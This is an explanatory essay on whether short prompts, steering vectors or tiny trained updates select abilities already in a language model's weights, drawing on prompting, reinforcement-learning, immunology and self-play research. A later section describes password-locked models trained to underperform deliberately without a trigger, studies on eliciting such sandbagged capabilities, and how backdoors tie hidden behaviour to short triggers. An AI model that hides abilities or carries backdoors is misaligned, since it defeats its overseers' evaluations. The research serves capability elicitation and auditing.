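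Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. With these prompts, it predicted coin flips almost as well as possible, both for coins of every kind and for the two-coin mixture. Past 50 flips, the predictions quickly got worse. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, so the transformer's design must be part of the reason the prompts worked.

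Nobody had trained this transformer to predict coins, so the prompt could not have selected a skill learned in training. The information about coins came from the 256,000 sample sequences that Genewein and colleagues used to tune the prompt. The transformer's random weights were useful, but the tuned numbers in the prompt determined what it did. Similarly, Ramanujan and colleagues used a mask of 61 million bits to find an image classifier inside a random network.

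Petrov and colleagues prove that a single soft position can, in principle, determine a transformer's answer to every possible one-token query. In the transformer they construct, the tuned vector at that position is a lookup table with one number for each query, and the transformer only reads out the right entry. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each answer takes 17 bits to specify, so the full table takes about 2.2 million bits. A hard token in the same position could select one of at most 131,072 such tables, a choice that carries 17 bits.

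No one has shown that trained models use soft prompts nearly so efficiently. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one soft vector, they found 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens, which is only about one bit more. They did not search exhaustively, so the true number is probably higher.

Soft prompts have a limit as well. A real number can in theory hold endless digits, but a transformer cannot respond to all of them. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that a small change to the prompt vectors can change the output by at most *L* times as much, where *L* depends on the transformer. Prompts that lie very close together are therefore interchangeable. If no vector is longer than *r* and outputs may be wrong by up to *ε*, a finite set of prompts can stand in for all the others, and the pigeonhole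 argument applies again. For a prompt of *p* positions and answers of *m* positions, the number *k* of arbitrary answers that the prompt can store is at most about

*k* ≈ (*p*/*m*) × log(3*Lr*/*ε*) / log(*r*/3*ε*)

Beyond that number, the share of possible sets of answers that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. Doubling the number of positions at most roughly doubles the number of answers a prompt can store. This result covers any transformer, trained or not, unlike the constructions with designed weights.

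Meyer and colleagues prove a second limit that holds however long the prompt is. In a very long prompt, one more token hardly changes the averages that attention computes, so at some point extra length stops adding anything. The limit is much too high to explain why language models do worse with very long inputs, although Meyer and colleagues present it as a formal explanation. BERT, a language model from 2018, has vectors of 768 numbers, and they put the greatest magnitude of these vectors at around 30. With those values, and with *L* set to 1, the formula gives a cap of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ stored answers. No prompt will come near that cap, so the observed decline in performance must have other causes.

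For transformers with a single layer, they prove a much tighter limit. When two queries end in the same token, the prompt affects the attention output at that token in nearly the same way for both, so it can produce only a small part of all possible pairs of answers. Adding more positions to the prompt does not remove this restriction. Petrov and colleagues' formula shows the same restriction for one head, where the prefix shifts every output towards the same vector.

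### Internal states that no text produces

A trigger can also be a small edit to the model. In activation steering, an engineer adds a fixed vector to one layer's activations (its internal vectors) while the model runs. This can change the tone or character of everything the model writes, but it does not by itself show that some prompt would have had the same effect.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations. There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one list of activations, so prompts reach only countably many points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost certainly gives a point that no prompt reaches.

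The proof covers random vectors and the kind engineers use most, which is the average activation over one set of texts minus the average over another. An engineer could choose a vector that makes the activations exactly match another prompt's, but Mishra and colleagues show that the match would almost surely break at the next token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero, given the random weights a model starts with before training.

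The theorem concerns exact equality between states, which limits what it implies about behaviour. It applies to any vector drawn at random, even one too small to change any word of the output. Adding such a vector would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but put it in a state that no prompt can reach. A prompt might also come close to a steered state, or produce the same behaviour from a very different one. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work, and their proof does not cover models that store numbers in rounded form, although all models on real computers round to some degree.

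Still, the result means we can't assume, as people often do, that a text could produce a behaviour just because steering can. Steering shows only that the weights and the added vector together can produce it, so the claim about text needs separate evidence. The vector also isn't a small trigger in terms of bits, since it may consist of thousands of numbers computed from many examples.

### Recognising a task and learning one

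The coin predictor learns from its prompt how often this particular coin lands heads. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains solved examples. The examples may only indicate which familiar task to do, or they may teach the model something new.

Pan, Gao and colleagues separated these two effects, which they called task recognition and task learning, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). In a task such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the experimenter can shuffle the labels at random. The prompt then still shows that the task is about reviews and opinions, but not which review deserves which label, so any remaining benefit comes from recognition. To test task learning, the experimenter can replace the labels with meaningless symbols and keep the pairing correct. The model then has to work out from the examples what each symbol stands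 for.

Models did better than chance even with shuffled labels in the prompt, but larger models and more examples helped little. When meaningless symbols replaced the labels, performance improved with both model size and the number of examples. So the same prompt format can help a model either recognize a task it already knows or learn a new mapping from inputs to labels, and larger models benefit more in the second case.

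It is hard to be certain that a task was absent from a language model's training data. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial data. Each prompt contained a series of points, each paired with a noisy value of the same hidden linear function, and the transformer had to predict the value at the next point. The researchers varied how many different functions appeared in training.

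When trained on few functions, the transformer behaved like the ideal predictor for its training mix. It used whichever training function best fitted the examples, so it failed on functions it had never seen. Above a certain number of training functions, it also solved new ones, and its predictions matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a linear function to noisy data.

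The change is surprising on the Bayesian account, because an ideal predictor trained on a million functions would give weight only to those million. Above the threshold, the transformer behaved as though every linear function were possible, which works less well on the training data but far better on new cases. Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but they list limited capacity and unfamiliar inputs among the reasons real networks may depart from it.

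Above the threshold, the weights contain a procedure for fitting lines, and the examples in the prompt determine which line it fits. The model constructs that particular function, which was never in the weights, although the prompt selects the procedure for doing so. Petrov and colleagues accept such cases. They cite work that found transformers fitting linear models in context by imitating gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights during training, and they regard this as the use of a transferable skill.

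They predicted that a model could not learn from its prompt to translate a language it had never seen, even if the prompt contained many translated sentences. In 2024, Google published a result that is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Its researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model then translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

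Aycock and colleagues later attributed almost all of the improvement to the book's translated examples and very little to its explanations of grammar, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model can learn from grammar explanations, but more direct evidence against the prediction, which was about translated examples.

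The prompt was about 250,000 tokens long. At 17 bits per token, it could hold roughly four million bits, enough for a vocabulary and a good deal of usage. The weights supplied English, a general ability to translate, and whatever Kalamang shares with better-known languages.

### What the length of a prompt indicates

The cases differ in how much the prompt had to supply:

| Case | What the prompt or prefix supplied | How the behaviour came about |
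|---|---|---|
| Doing one of four trained tasks | A choice among four, or 2 bits | Selection |
| Predicting a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time | The value 20 percent | Selection from a continuous range |
| Sorting digits and adding 1 | Two of four skills and their order, or about 4 bits | Recombination |
| Fitting a linear function absent from training | The function, in the form of examples | Construction by a stored procedure |
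| Translating Kalamang | Words and usage, up to about four million bits | Construction, with stored language skills |
| Predicting coins with an untrained transformer | 768 tuned numbers | Construction from random parts |

If a model has four skills and already has a way to chain them, 4 bits are enough to specify any of the 16 ordered pairs. A new behaviour can therefore need hardly more information than a familiar one, and ten tokens can easily trigger a combination of skills that the model has never used together.

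Even a long prompt may work by selection alone. The film reviews with shuffled labels are as long as those with correct labels, but they only indicate the task. The length of a hard prompt limits how much new material it can bring in, and the actual amount may be close to zero.

Changing the prompt's content gives better evidence of what the model took from it than measuring its length does. If someone swaps the meanings of two words throughout the Kalamang examples and the model's translations swap them too, the meanings came from the prompt. If the translations stay the same, the model already had the meanings.

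## Experiments in which a small change had a large effect

Suppose a few words, or a tiny edit to the weights, make a model much better at some task. Four questions help to tell whether the change selected an ability that the weights already encoded:

1. Does the same change work on a model that never had the relevant training? If so, that training did not make the difference.
2. How many bits does the change hold? A change of 200 bits cannot contain a skill that takes a million bits to describe.
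3. Does the model run for longer after the change? If so, it may be computing answers that it could not give before.
4. Does the model also do better on cases that the change could not have spelled out?

The evidence for selection is strongest when the change fails on the control model, contains few bits of information, adds no running time and helps with new cases.

### "Let's think step by step"

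In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kojima, Gu and colleagues put the sentence "Let's think step by step." after each question in 12 tests (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). The model wrote out some working, and then a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", got it to state a result.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (Kojima et al., 2022) tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, mostly on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, improved from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on MultiArith and from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K. With eight worked examples in the prompt instead, text-davinci-002 scored higher,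 reaching 93.0 percent on MultiArith and 48.7 percent on GSM8K.

The sentence is about seven tokens long, so it holds at most 119 bits, and it contains no arithmetic. An even shorter trigger, the word "First" followed by a comma, reached 77.3 percent on MultiArith. The same words preceded every answer, so they could not have specified any particular answer.

However, the sentence also lets the model do more computation, since the written steps serve as scratch paper. The sentence may have selected a habit of writing out steps, but the model worked out each answer as it wrote. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that needs little calculation, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

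The chance to write more text was not enough by itself to produce a large gain. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. The model scored 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!", although it was just as free to write before answering as it was with the other phrases.

The smaller models, which gained little or nothing, are the nearest thing to a control. But they differed in size and were probably trained on much the same kind of text. A better control would be a model of the same size whose training text contained no worked solutions. OpenAI had not published the details of text-davinci-002's training data, so nobody outside the company could say how many worked solutions the data contained.

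### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning without a special prompt because post-training taught them to. Some learned this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Others learned it by distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

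In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this ability existed before post-training. They paired each of nine reasoning models with the base model it came from. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity, then trained one steering vector per category to push the base model towards that kind of step.

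The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. The base model is steered only when the two models would choose different next tokens. The reasoning model's activations then determine a category, and the vector for that category steers the base model. A small extra network sets the steering strength.

For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens recovered about 76 percent of the gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three mathematics tests. On GSM8K, steering raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, while its reasoning version scored 97.2. Small models raise the average. On the two harder tests, the pairs with 7 and 32 billion weights recovered between 49 and 60 percent of the gap.

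Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering carries too little information to push the model token by token to correct answers. The number of bits available makes this less certain. In a 1,000-token answer with 100 steered tokens, the choice of positions can carry about 460 bits and the choice among 15 categories about 390 more, which is far more than it takes to write down the answer to a school mathematics problem. A system that can usually solve the problem also makes these choices anew each time.

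Steering towards a random category reduced recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs tested. Random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering. This shows that the learned vectors have a specific effect, but the base model still depends on the reasoning model to determine which one to use and when.

Steering recovered only 11 percent of the gap for the four distilled models, less than for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Model size and family do not explain the whole difference, because one pair of each type shared the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, steering recovered 94 percent of the gap between that base model and the version trained by reinforcement learning, but 32 percent of the gap to the distilled version. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use mechanisms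 they already had, whereas distillation added new ones. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

### Thirteen trained numbers

An edit that stays the same for every question is easier to count. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed all the main weight matrices of a model using very few adjustable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each matrix *W* with

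*W*′ = *W* + *U* Σ (*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ) *V*ᵀ

Here *U*, Σ and *V* describe the two directions in which *W* has its strongest effect, and the *P* matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which many matrices can share. If these numbers are all zero, the model is unchanged.

Training 13 numbers by reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7.6 billion weights, from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about as much as twelve ordinary tokens. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95 percent, and training even a single number added about 4 points.

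Finding the numbers took much more information than they hold. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, so the verifier checked 90,000 answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, the model scored only 83 percent. They suggest that imitation wastes space on details of the text that are irrelevant to getting the answer right.

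Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a guarantee for small updates like the one that Yu and colleagues derived for short prompts. If an update of *C* bits achieves some success rate on *m* training problems, with *n* sampled answers to each, then with probability 1 − *δ* its success rate on new problems from the same source is lower by at most

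(1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence when *n* is large. The guarantee holds no matter how the researchers found the update. But it requires the training problems to be a fresh random sample, so it does not apply if the model saw them in pre-training.

Zhu and colleagues also extended the result beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They first trained a larger update by reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny updates kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance of ordinary LoRA.

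The effect varies greatly between model families. Morris and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models from four families. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, training four numbers raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by 6.9 points with reinforcement learning and by 10.3 with a different search method. Ordinary LoRA with 81 million numbers raised it by 28.5 points. Training up to four numbers by reinforcement learning raised the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

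The same kind of edit has a large effect in some models and almost none in others of similar size. The effect must therefore depend on something already in the weights, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether that is skill at mathematics.

### Format, length and leaked questions

A model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise text-davinci-002's accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when Kojima and colleagues changed only the words that introduced the answer, the model reached 54.3 percent without writing out any reasoning. On MultiArith, the same change added just 5 points, so format explains little of the phrase's effect on arithmetic.

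It may explain more of the result with 13 numbers. In the experiment that gave the headline result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76 percent on GSM8K before this training. Morris and colleagues list it at 88.2 percent in a second experiment with a different set-up, where 13 numbers raised it to 91.8 percent, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

The second experiment also showed larger gains on harder tests, such as a rise from 64.6 to 74.6 percent on MATH-500. But its scores for the untrained model came from another team's paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in how the teams ran the test. Kulkarni and colleagues measured scores the same way before and after training, and on MATH-500 even ordinary LoRA improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 2.9 points.

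This may be partly because they cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072 during training and found that larger updates tended to produce longer answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, in particular the length of the answers. An update of a few numbers might be enough for that. If so, the update selects a habit of working for longer, as "Let's think step by step" does, and the extra computation accounts for some of the gain.

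The questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in the pre-training data. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen and cite a study that found evidence of it. A small edit would then still select something in the weights, but it would be remembered answers rather than a way of solving problems. The differences between model families fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Qwen was simply pre-trained on more mathematics, rather than on these questions.

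The steering experiment does not help decide between them, because all four of its models trained by reinforcement learning were also built on Qwen2.5. Problems written after a model's training ended would be a better test.

### Password-locked models

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer what the weights held beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, removed this uncertainty by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password was usually the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and the end of the prompt.

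Their definition of having a capability resembles the distinction between selection and construction. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four kinds of task: programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by training the locked model on good answers. They scored it on problems they had not used in any of the training.

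On the tasks with long answers, one good answer often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because its answers are single letters, which give a model much less to learn from than whole solutions do.

In a variant where each subject had its own password, good answers in one subject still usually unlocked the others, even though those answers could not have contained the answers in another subject. On MMLU the model answered without writing out any working, so extra running time cannot explain the improvement there.

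The design includes a partial control. Greenblatt and colleagues made the weak model by training Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems. For programming, that was about 380 problems, yet Pythia-1B remained much weaker, whereas one answer restored most of the locked model's ability. But Pythia-1B is far smaller than the locked model, so a model of the same size without the hidden training would have been a fairer control.

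Recovery failed or fell short in several cases:

- Good explanations of code mistakes, written by a different model, never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password. The strong model's own explanations did.
- Answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own level, but often left it well below its hidden one.
- Reinforcement learning without any good answers worked for programming and for explaining mistakes, but did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved those problems, so there was little success to reinforce.

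A locked model can therefore have an ability that a reasonable attempt fails to bring out. The lock may also be unusually easy to undo, because the researchers added it to a model that already had the ability. To check this, they trained small transformers from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to digits, with half the functions locked from the start. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small.

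Later studies have used the same design. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) repeats the password lock on eleven models and changes their activations instead of training them. The method needs about 40 pairs of examples. For the locked models, however, it takes its target activations from runs with the password, so it cannot be used to find an unknown ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) does not use the password. Supplying the opening of the model's answer was enough to recover part of the hidden ability, without examples or training.

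Both of these studies also include a harder lock, which trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* treats this lock as the limit of its method's robustness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for reasons of their own.

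To create a backdoor, someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular word or pattern appears in its input, and then to do something else. The trigger can be very short because training has already put both the behaviour and its link to the trigger into the weights. Backdoors, like passwords, show that short triggers can select behaviours in real language models.

Greenblatt and colleagues showed that a few good answers can quickly bring back an ability a model is known to have. This does not prove the reverse, that a quick improvement means the model already had the ability. To conclude that, one also has to know how often a few good answers improve a model that lacks the ability.

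### Which controls are missing

The experiments answer the four questions as follows:

| Experiment | Model without the relevant training | Bits in the change | Same running time? | Better on new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | None; smaller models gained little | At most 119 | No | Yes |
| Steering a base model | None | About 850 per 1,000-token answer, plus the vectors | No, a second model runs alongside | Yes |
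| 13 trained numbers | None; other families gained less | 208 | Probably not | Yes, unless the questions had leaked |
| Unlocking with good answers | A much smaller model stayed weak | A few thousand for a short solution | Yes on MMLU | Yes |

These experiments make it very likely that most of the information behind the improvements was already in the weights. A few hundred bits are too few to encode English, arithmetic and the conventions of word problems, and the changes helped with questions that nobody had used to find them. But a few hundred bits are enough to make a model combine skills in a new way, or work for longer with skills it already uses. There is direct evidence that the whole ability was in place only for the password-locked models, because the researchers had put it there and could switch it on with the password.

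Vergara-Browne and colleagues came closest to the missing control when they tried and failed to teach school mathematics to a model with random weights. That model could not read English either, so its failure does not show which part of the pre-training mattered. A more useful control would compare two models of the same size and design, one trained on text with the mathematics removed. If the 13-number edit improved both models equally, it would probably be changing how they answer questions in general. If it improved only the model that had seen mathematics, and did so on new problems without making the answers longer, the case that the edit selects a mathematical skill would be much stronger.

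## Repeated steps that build what one trigger could not pick out

Adding a sentence to a prompt, or 13 numbers to the weights, changes a model once, and the number of bits in that change limits how much information it can add. But a short trigger can also start a process that repeatedly tries something, tests it and builds on what works. After enough rounds, the result can hold far more information than the trigger did.

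Suppose a process produces 1,024 candidates and keeps the best. That choice adds at most 10 bits of information. If the process then makes 1,024 variations of the winner and chooses again, it can add another 10 bits. After 1,000 rounds, the choices can have added up to 10,000 bits, about 59 times as many as a ten-token trigger holds.

Those bits are new to the system if the choice comes from a person, a living environment or a new set of data. If it comes from a program that was part of the system from the start, it follows from what was already there. The description length then hardly grows, as the bound for closed systems requires, and the rounds add computation instead.

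### How the body makes antibodies

Biologists had a similar dispute about antibodies. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, called an antigen, and helps the body disable it. Around 1900, the German scientist Paul Ehrlich proposed that cells carry ready-made antibodies, and that a toxin only causes the cells to release more of the kind that fits it.

*The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) describes why most scientists gave this idea up. Animals turned out to make antibodies against harmless proteins such as those in egg white. Karl Landsteiner then showed that they could make antibodies against almost any synthetic chemical attached to a carrier protein, including newly invented ones that evolution could hardly have prepared them for.

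Scientists concluded that the antigen must supply the design. In the version that the chemist Linus Pauling published in 1940, an antibody starts as a protein chain with no fixed shape and folds around the antigen, much as plaster takes the shape of a mould. *How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* explains that the genome seemed too small to hold genes for the billions of antibodies in each person. Scientists therefore reasoned that the information had to be in the trigger, whereas the counting argument about prompts leads to the opposite conclusion.

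Pauling's theory explained why antibodies fit so well, but little else. It required the antigen to be present for as long as the body made the antibody, which is hard to reconcile with how fast antibody levels rise. It also did not explain why the body normally does not attack its own molecules. *Living in a Hostile World* adds that people are born with antibodies to antigens they have not yet encountered, and that a second dose of an antigen produces a faster and stronger response.

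In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the body makes small amounts of many different antibodies in advance, and that an antigen picks out the ones that bind to it. Two years later the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet applied this idea to cells, proposing that each cell carries one kind of antibody on its surface and multiplies when an antigen binds to that antibody.

Experiments supported Burnet's theory. In 1958, Nossal and Lederberg found evidence that the descendants of a single antibody-producing cell all make the same antibody. Ada and Byrt later injected animals with a radioactive antigen, and the animals then no longer responded to its ordinary form. The radiation probably killed the cells that bound the antigen, which means those cells were there before the immune response began.

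Burnet had not explained how a limited genome could produce so many kinds of cell. One proposal was that different light and heavy protein chains pair up to form antibodies, so 3,000 genes for each type of chain would give 9 million pairs from only 6,000 genes. Another was that a few genes mutate rapidly during an animal's life. In 1976 Susumu Tonegawa showed that antibody-producing cells join stretches of DNA that lie apart in other cells, which allows a modest number of gene segments to form a great many genes, just as Queneau's strips of verse combine to form a great many poems.

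Up to this point, the antigen only selects cells. The selected cells then go through affinity maturation, which makes their antibodies bind the antigen more strongly. As the cells multiply, an enzyme makes their antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than other genes. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful. The cells compete for a limited supply of antigen and for survival signals from other immune cells, and those that bind better get more of both. The survivors mutate and compete again. Over several weeks, binding can become a hundred times stronger or more, and the resulting antibodies contain mutations the animal did not inherit.

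The genome supplies the segments, the enzyme and the competition. The mutations are random, and the antigen determines which of them survive. If one cell in eight survives a round, selection adds at most 3 bits to the surviving line, so ten rounds can add up to 30. Some of the information in a mature antibody therefore does come from the antigen, a few bits at a time, through which cells survive, although Pauling was wrong that the antigen acts as a mould. The antigen must remain present for this to work, so at this stage it acts as a verifier as well as a trigger.

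### Ashby on regulation in stages

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the variety a regulator can counter is limited by the variety of its own responses. Ashby also explained how a designer can achieve more than this limit seems to allow, by using a small capacity for choice to pick a machine that will make further choices. In his account, genes work this way. They hold too little information to specify a response to every situation, but they can specify a mechanism that "will inevitably tend to adapt to that particular environment", in a passage quoted on the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. The environment supplies the remaining variety, so the law still holds for the whole system.

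How long this takes depends on whether partial successes last. Ashby compared three cases in *Design for a Brain*, and his arithmetic applies directly to the table of 1,000 yes/no answers from the counting argument. Suppose someone guesses at random once a second:

- If a judge reveals only whether the whole table is right, finding it takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds.
- If the judge checks one answer at a time and the guesser keeps each right one before going on to the next, it takes about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.
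- If the guesser works on all the answers at once and keeps the right ones each time, it takes about 11 seconds.

The guesser ends up with the same 1,000 bits in every case, all from the judge. This takes seconds or minutes if the process can save partial results, but otherwise it will never finish.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no examples of human play. It had the rules, a search program and a neural network with random weights. Its training repeated the following steps:

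1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result.
2. The search program uses these outputs to explore about 800 continuations, spending more of them on promising moves. This usually finds a better move than the network would alone.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game.

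For each position, the adjustment mainly reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ ln *p*ₐ

where *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), *v* is the predicted result, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*ₐ is the probability that the network gave that move. The next search then starts from better predictions and finds better moves, which gives the network something better to learn from.

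In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on a large set of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Search made its predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, much stronger. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves by itself and 5,185 with search. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games.

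AlphaZero's chess network has more than 20 million weights, which take up over 300 million bits, while the rules of chess fit on a few pages. In principle, anyone with the rules, the training program and the random seed could repeat the run and get the same weights, so the network's description length is no more than the combined length of those three. The initial network did not contain the trained network's knowledge of openings and endgames in any useful sense. That knowledge follows from the rules, but deriving it takes an enormous amount of calculation.

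Chess is a very favourable case because a program can use the rules to score every game correctly with very little computation, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for the many questions that no rulebook can settle, and described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). In the amplification step, a person splits a question that is too hard for the current model into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines their answers. In the distillation step, training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the improved model on harder questions.

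Christiano and his co-authors tested models on five tasks whose questions can be split into easier ones. One task was to apply a permutation many times. Suppose a table gives, for each of 64 numbers, the number that comes next, and the question is which number comes 64 steps after 5. A person can split this in two, first asking which number comes 32 steps after 5 and then which comes 32 steps after that. A model that can do one step can learn to do two, then four, and after six doublings it can do 64. In the experiments, an automatic procedure took the place of the person, and the models learned to solve all five tasks without seeing correct answers to the hard questions.

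The table in the question supplies the facts, and the rule for splitting questions is short. Nearly everything else is computation that distillation stores in the weights. If each question splits into ten, an answer after six rounds represents the work of answering a million smaller questions. The approach depends on hard questions splitting into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole. The test tasks were chosen because they split this way, and it is much less clear that questions in medicine or law do.

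### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies a self-play loop to a language model that can already program. The model writes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. In each task, it must find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs the code to check that each task is valid and to get the right answer.

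The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the model's success rate on the task, which favours tasks it solves only occasionally. This training raised the average score of a Qwen2.5 programming model with 7 billion weights from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on programming tests. Llama 3.1-8B gained only about 3 points overall.

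The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the self-play stage. The algorithm starts from a model already pre-trained on a vast amount of human text and code. The judgement comes from a Python interpreter. Its outputs follow from the code, so they add almost nothing to the description length, but the model could not reliably have worked them out alone.

R-Zero, a related system from 2025, has no such program. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another tries to solve them, and the most common answer counts as correct. A base model with 4 billion weights improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds, as the problems got harder.

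### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These gains could mean that a model learned something new, or that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

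1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so a problem that a model solves one time in 100 has a 92 percent chance of counting as solved at 256 attempts.

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For one run with Qwen2.5-7B, they measured this on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training:

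| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a base model solved 23 within the allowed attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

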